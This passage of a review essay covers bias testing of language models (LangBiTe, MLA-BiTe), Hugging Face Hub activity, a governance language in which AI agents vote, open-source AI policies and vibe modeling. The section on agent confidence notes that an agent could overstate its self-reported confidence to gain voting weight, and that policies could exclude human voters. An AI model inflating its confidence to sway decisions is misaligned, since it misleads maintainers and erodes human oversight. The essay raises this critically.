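LangBiTe adds an instruction to each prompt on how to reply, such as to answer only "agree" or "disagree", and sends the prompt to the model. It then searches the reply for the expected answer. If the expected answer is "agree", a model that agrees about gay and bisexual people but disagrees about gay and heterosexual people passes the first test and fails the second. Other templates ask for machine-readable probabilities that members of different communities have some trait.

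A second language model can review the failed tests, so it can correct a wrongful fail but not a wrongful pass. LangBiTe then reports how well each model met the requirements. Morales and colleagues stress that users can trace the results to these requirements, so an ethics committee could see which of its concerns a failed test relates to.

### The multilingual extension

People translated the Spanish and Catalan libraries by hand, which is hard to repeat for many languages. In *Mind the Language Gap* (2025), Buscemi, Lothritz, Cabot and four colleagues instead used a language model to translate and reword the templates. Their extension, MLA-BiTe, does this before LangBiTe fills the gaps in each template, so all the prompts from one template differ only in the communities they name.

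In February 2025 the researchers tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Llama 3 405B and a version of Gemini 1.5 in English, Spanish, French, German, Catalan and Luxembourgish. GPT-4o and Claude performed best, passing around 75% of the tests, and Llama performed worst. On average, the models did best in English and worst in Luxembourgish, though GPT-4o in Catalan had the second-highest score of any model in any language. Newer models have since replaced all four.

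Buscemi and colleagues conclude that the models show more bias in languages with less training data. This may be true, but the test cannot separate bias from other problems. GPT-4o translated the templates, and the researchers compared machine translations with human ones only for English, Spanish and Catalan. A poor translation into Luxembourgish could make a model fail a test it would otherwise pass. The researchers also acknowledge that GPT-4o may have had an advantage with templates it had translated itself.

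When LangBiTe could not read a reply, it retried up to three times and then discarded the test. It discarded more than 10% of tests in six of the 42 combinations of language and concern. Unreadable replies mostly affected templates that require a structured reply, which make up 42 of the 65 templates on sexism and 46 of the 98 on racism. Scores on those two concerns are therefore less reliable than one would expect from the number of templates.

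### Who decides what counts as unbiased

All of these scores depend on someone deciding which answer is unbiased. Few people would object to the expected answer on civil rights, but the expected answer on politics is easier to dispute. LangBiTe's standard political templates deal mostly with US politics and expect the model to take no position. Most of the models took a side and failed. Buscemi and colleagues accept that US-centred templates may measure political bias poorly elsewhere. It is also debatable whether a model should stay neutral on every political question.

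The group responds by letting users write their own templates and expected answers. Buscemi and colleagues want people without technical training, such as human resources staff and ethics committees, to be able to check a model against their own values. LIST's website offers the option of creating a test suite with new templates.

This works well for an organisation choosing a model for its own use, but the results are weaker evidence for outsiders, because a company could write tests it knows its model will pass, and organisations with different tests cannot compare results. LIST also publishes a leaderboard of models, which requires a single set of expected answers, so LIST has to choose them. UOC (2024) suggests that LangBiTe can help users comply with the EU's AI Act, but a regulator would need to see the tests as well as the score.

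Even when a test's expected answers are good, a model may agree that everyone deserves equal rights and still rank job applicants unfairly. Buscemi and colleagues recognise that matching keywords can miss subtler prejudice.

### Activity and transparency on the Hugging Face Hub

Whether anyone uses such documentation and tests depends partly on the site where developers share their models. Ait, Cánovas Izquierdo and Cabot (2023) published a plan for studying the Hugging Face Hub before doing the analysis. They asked which collaboration features the Hub offers, compared with sites such as GitHub, and how people use it.

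The results, published in January 2025, describe the Hub as of October 2023, when it had 636,072 public repositories, including 381,240 models. Ait and colleagues found that people mostly used it to store finished work. Of the repositories at least six months old, 85.65% had been active for no more than a month. Repositories had an average of 1.54 contributors. The median number of downloads was zero overall and about 2.2 million among the 100 most downloaded.

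The Hub had no issue tracker or code review. Organisations could give their members roles, but nobody could set roles or permissions for individual repositories. The kind of governance file Cabot recommends would have little to regulate in most of these repositories, where one or two people upload something and leave it alone.

The researchers also interviewed five users. Two developers said they usually chose models by their downloads or likes, which favours already popular models. One of them had struggled to find a model that handled Luxembourgish properly.

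In *The AI Community Building the Future*, Osborne, Ding and Kirk (2024) found the same concentration. Of the 348,181 models they examined, 1% accounted for 99% of downloads. They point out that activity in ordinary open-source software is also very uneven, so concentration alone does not set AI apart.

Choksi, Mandel and Benthall (2025), in *The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models*, note that programmers can discuss and change source code line by line, whereas a model is usually the fixed result of an expensive training run, and its developers rarely update it. Of 1,122,334 models on the Hub up to December 2024, only 8.5% had any discussion or pull request. Ait and colleagues had found a share of 7.84% in October 2023, so it had hardly changed while the number of models had almost tripled. Choksi and colleagues found a few lasting communities, but most models soon fell out of use. They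 argue that open models are difficult to govern without such communities.

Transparency is also low. Choksi and colleagues cite earlier research in which only 14% of models declared their training datasets, 18% documented possible biases and 31% specified a licence. These figures come from a single count, so they do not show whether transparency is declining.

The low rates are hard to reconcile with the view that authors document what guidelines ask for, because the Hub gives developers a template for this information. The difference may arise because journals and conferences can reject papers, while the Hub accepts almost anything. In October 2023, it held 67,341 repositories that contained only a settings file.

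## Voting rules for AI agents and checkable specifications, 2025 and 2026

AI agents now write and review code in open-source projects, many of which have never written down how their human members make decisions. Cabot has responded by extending two older lines of his work. He and three colleagues have designed a language for writing governance rules under which agents can vote. In papers he wrote alone, he argues that an AI system should draft a specification that people can check before any code is generated.

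### The 25-project count in 2025

In *Towards Automated Governance*, Ait, Cánovas Izquierdo and colleagues (2025) first repeated the 2023 count of the 25 most-starred software projects on GitHub. Two projects (8%) covered all four matters on the researchers' list, as in 2023. Seventeen (68%) covered some of them and six (24%) covered none. The share with partial information was 32% in 2023, so this looks like a large improvement.

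Most of the rise came from projects that describe how to contribute. Only four of the 25 stated how long a review takes, five explained how to become a contributor, and six explained who accepts code and how. The two complete projects covered all three subjects, which leaves nine mentions among the 17 partial ones, so at least eight of those explained only how to contribute. None of the 25 had a governance.md file, and none used a formal language for its rules.

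### A language in which agents can vote

The 2015 language had roles, deadlines and voting rules but no way to describe an AI agent. Its replacement has four main parts:

- The scope is what a rule applies to: a whole project, an activity such as testing, or a single task such as a patch.
- The participants are people and agents, alone or grouped by role. Each can have a vote value, which makes their vote count for more or less. A person can have a profile, and an agent can have ratings for autonomy, confidence and how well it explains itself.
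- The policy sets how participants decide: by majority, by consensus, or through a leader, with a fallback if the leader does not act. Under "lazy consensus", silence counts as agreement.
- The conditions include deadlines, a minimum number of participants, and the exclusion of particular people.

Projects can combine policies. One project might require AI reviewers to approve a patch before its maintainers vote, while another might accept approval from either group.

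A decision engine applies the rules on GitHub. When someone opens a pull request, the engine finds the policy that covers it and sets the deadline. It records each eligible reviewer's verdict as a vote, along with the reasons and the time. At the deadline it counts the votes and carries out the decision, for example by merging the code.

In an example from Modeling Languages, changes to a project's Chinese documentation need a supermajority within seven days, and the votes of people who speak Chinese count for more. Agents can vote too, with a weight "based on the confidence they have on the results".

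### What an agent's confidence is worth

The example policy in *Towards Automated Governance* names three maintainers. Joe, a person, has a vote value of 0.7. Mike, an agent, has a confidence of 0.8. The policy excludes Paul, the third maintainer, from this vote. A change needs 40% of the vote within ten days.

Ait and colleagues do not give the formula for adding up votes, so this calculation is only an illustration. If Mike's confidence serves as its voting weight, as the blog post suggests, the total weight is 0.7 + 0.8 = 1.5. Joe then has 0.7 / 1.5, or 47% of the vote, and Mike has 0.8 / 1.5, or 53%. Either can approve the change even if the other votes against it.

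The low threshold matters more here than the weights, because even with equal votes Mike and Joe would each have 50% and could approve the change alone. If the project required more than half of the vote, only Mike could approve a change alone. Under the same rule, lowering Mike's confidence from 0.8 to 0.6 would reduce its share to 46%, and the agent would then need Joe's agreement.

In the example, whoever writes the policy file sets Mike's confidence, but the blog post's wording suggests that the agent reports its own confidence in each result. If so, an agent that overstates its confidence gains votes, regardless of the quality of its reviews.

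In *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting*, Meyen, Sigg and colleagues describe weighting votes by confidence as the best method in theory if the confidence ratings are accurate and independent of one another. AI agents may meet neither condition. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that agents built on the same underlying model may make the same mistakes, so three votes from such agents may be worth little more than one.

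A project could reduce the problem by basing an agent's weight on how often its earlier reviews proved right. *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination* (2026) models a related safeguard, in which agents first learn how reliable they are from feedback on a series of tasks, then vote only when their confidence exceeds a threshold. The 2025 language can record confidence, but Ait and colleagues do not propose a way to check it.

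The language remains a proof of concept. The researchers translated several real projects' policies into it, and the group's *Governance Decision Engine* repository contains tests that replay pull requests from Kubernetes. These tests can check whether the engine follows a rule correctly, but not whether contributors would accept its decisions or whether a project would run better. Like the 2015 language, this one has a form-based editor, according to the README of *A DSL to define and enforce governance policies*.

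No published field study has yet tested the language in a project. Ait and colleagues plan to compare contributions before and after projects adopt explicit rules, and to check whether the projects follow them. This would directly test Cabot's earlier prediction about participation, but it would have the same weakness as the data.table study if it didn't include similar projects for comparison.

### Communities of agents in MOSAICO

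The language is also meant for groups mostly of agents. It is partly funded by MOSAICO, an EU project that runs from January 2025 to December 2027 and is building a platform where many AI agents develop software together. Garcia-Dominguez (2025), in a presentation titled *MOSAICO*, lists 12 partners in nine countries and says LIST is responsible for the governance language and decision engine. Companies will try the platform in banking, aerospace, immersive technologies and the Internet of Things.

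In *MOSAICO*, Tisi, Cabot and colleagues argue that individual agents will always make some things up, but that groups of agents can improve accuracy by voting and debating. A collaboration agent splits up the work. Solution agents then propose answers, and supervision agents judge them and state how confident they are. If the policy calls for a simple majority, the decision engine counts the opinions. If it calls for consensus, a separate agent leads a discussion among the supervision agents.

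This discussion may also aim to raise the supervision agents' confidence above a threshold in the policy. That could be counterproductive, because agents can persuade one another to be more confident without finding a better answer. The platform will keep a record of the discussion, which would at least let people check for this afterwards. The planned language will also cover how much an agent trusts itself and how much other agents and people trust it. This is a better basis for voting weights than the agent's self-assessment alone.

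MOSAICO has to supply these rules itself because the common standards for communication between agents lack them. Kang and Diponegoro (2026) examined five such standards in *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* and found that none supports voting. The five include the Model Context Protocol (MCP) and A2A, which Garcia-Dominguez says MOSAICO plans to combine.

People take part in a MOSAICO decision only if the policy allows it. Cabot had taken a firmer position in his own opinion article, *Is Coding Dead?* (2024), which ends with the advice that "The AI proposes but the human decides." A project could write that principle into a policy, but the language would also allow a policy with no human voters.

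### The rules that projects are writing

Open-source projects have meanwhile written their own AI rules, most of which keep people responsible. In *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*, Hora and Robbes (2026) examined 1,000 popular GitHub repositories and found AI policies for contributors in 118. Of these policies, 60 welcome AI-assisted contributions, 32 permit them and 26 discourage them. Of the same 118, 88 require a person to oversee the work. The policy of uv, a tool for Python programmers, excludes autonomous agents.

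Hora and Robbes also report that 60 policies require contributors to disclose their use of AI. This overstates how strict the policies are, because one of the paper's examples, Electron's policy, only encourages disclosure. Other policies ask for disclosure when AI wrote a "significant" or "substantial" part of the code, without defining those terms. Such wording supports Cabot's argument for more precise rules.

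These policies respond mainly to the burden of reviewing AI-assisted contributions. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *To Ban or not to Ban?*, studied 67 projects and found that AI had made pull requests easier to produce but not easier to check. Maintainers of Metasploit, a security tool, described AI-assisted submissions that looked neat but did nothing they were supposed to do. At Node.js, a member of the technical committee submitted a 19,000-line pull request written with Claude Code, and more than 80 developers signed a petition to ban AI-assisted contributions.

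Yang and colleagues sort the projects by their main approach. Forty accept AI-assisted work under specific conditions, such as disclosure or proof of testing. Fourteen, including the emulator QEMU, reject it, often because they are unsure who owns the copyright. The other 13, including curl, apply the same standards however the contributor wrote the code. The researchers found many of the projects by following links from one policy to another, so these counts do not measure how common each approach is across open source.

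The median repository in that sample adopted its policy in November 2025. As with the Debian projects' contributing files, the rules seem to have followed a surge in activity. They mostly concern whether a contributor understands the code, has tested it and will answer for it, whereas the 2025 governance language from Ait and colleagues concentrates on who votes and how the votes count. The Jaeger project, which develops a monitoring tool, describes code review as "a discussion between people, not bots", which leaves little room for giving an agent a vote.

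In *Making Agent-Mediated Contributions Governable*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) make a rival proposal that is closer to what projects ask for. They audited 50 repositories and found none with a complete set of rules for AI-assisted contributions. Under their proposal, a project would define risk levels and the evidence required for each in a file called the Agent Governance Manifest. A contributor's AI agent would prepare the evidence, the contributor would confirm it, and a maintainer would check it and decide.

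Gao and colleagues tested the manifest with 15 reviewers. The reviewers identified a contribution's exact risk label in 37 of 38 cases with the manifest and 15 of 37 without it. They also rated the support at 6.14 out of 7, up from 3.27. The manifest exists to make such labels explicit, so these results are less impressive than they look, and the researchers did not show that reviewers caught more faulty code. Another 15 people used agents to prepare evidence for 45 tasks, and 41 of the packages passed a strict check of their structure.

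The two proposals could work together. A manifest would set the evidence a pull request needs, and a governance policy would set who judges it. For projects short of reviewers, the manifest addresses the more urgent problem. Agent voters would save maintainers time only if they trusted the agents' verdicts enough not to repeat the review.

### Cabot's objection to vibe coding

Cabot's other proposal concerns how people and AI systems write code. It comes from model-driven engineering, in which developers describe a system in explicit diagrams or specifications, and a program generates code from them. Engineers call these specifications "models", the same word used for AI models. Low-code platforms use this method to let people build applications with little programming.

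In *Is Coding Dead?*, Cabot was enthusiastic about combining low-code platforms with generative AI and predicted that people would one day program in plain English. He also warned that AI-written code could contain bugs, security holes and social biases, which could, for example, lead a mortgage application to treat people of colour unfairly.

By 2025 many people were practising "vibe coding", in which they ask a language model for a program and keep requesting changes until the result seems to work. In a post on Modeling Languages, Cabot wrote that vibe coding "should never be used" for more than throwaway projects, because preparing the result for real use requires coding expertise and testing and repairing it takes as long as writing the program in the traditional way. In the paper *Vibe Modeling*, Cabot (2025) is milder. He calls the method ideal for prototypes and personal projects and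 expects it to keep growing.

### Vibe modeling

In his alternative, vibe modeling, a user describes the system in conversation and an AI agent drafts a specification instead of code. The user and the agent then refine it, with help from a modeling expert if the system is complex or critical. A rule-based generator turns the finished specification into the code, the database and whatever else the system needs, and it always produces the same code from the same specification.

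A librarian might ask an agent for a system to manage loans and first receive a diagram of members, books and loans. She could notice that it allows two members to borrow the same copy at once, and have the agent correct it before writing any code. With vibe coding, she would have to find the mistake in the program itself or discover it when two members came for the same copy.

Cabot claims that with this method, people without coding expertise can check the specification more easily than they could check code, and nobody has to check the code again each time the generator runs. The second claim depends on the quality of the generator, but developers can test a generator thoroughly once and use it for many projects. The code can still be no better than the specification. If the librarian forgets to mention reserved books, the generator will produce a system without reservations.

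The first claim is more doubtful. Cabot admits that users need some modeling knowledge, and a reader of his blog post objected that statecharts, which describe how a system behaves, require real expertise to write, understand and test. According to the studies Cabot reviews, language models still have trouble identifying how the parts of a system are related. A layperson could easily miss such errors in a diagram.

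In *Vibe Modeling*, Cabot suggests having several agents propose competing specifications, but notes that users without technical expertise may be unable to judge which is best. He would have agents vote on the proposals under a governance policy, as in MOSAICO. But if users cannot compare specifications, it is hard to see how they can reliably check one.

### Three routes from a request to code

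The group is developing these ideas in BESSER, its open-source low-code platform. *Low-code and no-code with BESSER to create and deploy smart web applications* (2026) describes how users model an application's data, its screens and any AI agents it includes, then generate the application and put it online. BESSER has a chatbot for vibe modeling. Outside agents can also connect to BESSER through MCP to build a specification and run its generators. The first version of that connection covers only models of an application's data and rules, according to Modeling Languages.

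Cabot (2026), in *Vibe-driven model-based engineering*, sets out three routes, to which a post on Modeling Languages gives names.

| Route | Specification | Code | What people can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional low-code development | A person writes it | A rule-based generator produces it | The specification, and the generator once for all projects |
| Vibe modeling | AI drafts it and a person corrects it | A rule-based generator produces it | The same as in traditional low-code development |
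| Full vibe-driven engineering | AI drafts it and a person may correct it | AI writes it from the specification | The specification, but someone must also test whether the code follows it |

The last route is a considerable change from 2025, when Cabot presented rule-based generation as the way to avoid unpredictable AI-written code. He now accepts such code where no generator supports the target platform, or for features that are hard to specify, such as visual styling. A team could generate the core of a system by rule and have AI improve its appearance. It could also use quick AI-written prototypes to check the specification with future users, then generate the final system by rule.

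In the last route, the specification still gives the AI precise instructions and gives testers something to compare the result with, but a correct specification no longer guarantees correct code. In his blog post, Cabot would also let users either open and validate the specification or "just accept" it, which weakens the other check, the user's review. A user who accepts it unread is close to vibe coding again, though BESSER would tell the AI to use rule-based generators where possible.

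Another reader of the blog suggested having AI write templates for a code generator instead of the final code. Developers could test each template and then reuse it. Cabot agreed that this was "a real possibility". It would restore much of the predictability lost with the last route.

Cabot also wants every AI-proposed element of a specification to have a confidence score, and a record kept of who proposed and approved each change. Even if the scores were unreliable, the record would let a team trace a fault to the decision that caused it.

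### How the 2025 judgement has aged

Cabot's "never" now looks too strong if it covers all AI-written code. *Knowledge-Based Pull Requests* (2026) cites a comparison of 40,214 pull requests, 33,596 of them by AI agents, from 2,807 repositories. Projects accepted a smaller share of the agents' pull requests than of people's, but merged the accepted ones faster. The lower acceptance rate may reflect worse code, unwanted features or a dislike of AI, and the faster merging may mean that the agents' changes were smaller.

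However, maintainers can review a pull request before they merge it, whereas Cabot was criticising people who use code they cannot check. The 2026 evidence supports him on that narrower point. About three-quarters of the AI policies that Hora and Robbes found require human oversight, and many projects that welcome AI still want contributors to understand what they submit.

His claim that repairs take as long as writing the program from scratch is harder to defend. He offered no measurements, and he acknowledges in both papers that coding agents can now write tests, run them and fix the errors they find. As agents improve at this, the main advantage of a specification may be that people can use it to check whether the AI understood what they wanted. Tests written by the same AI may not reveal a misunderstanding.

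By November 2026 the front page of Modeling Languages was promoting BESSER as "cheaper and more reliable than with plain vibe coding". *Vibe-driven model-based engineering* contains no experiment that compares the two approaches. A fair test would have similar users build the same application with each approach, then compare the remaining faults, the hours spent and the computing costs.
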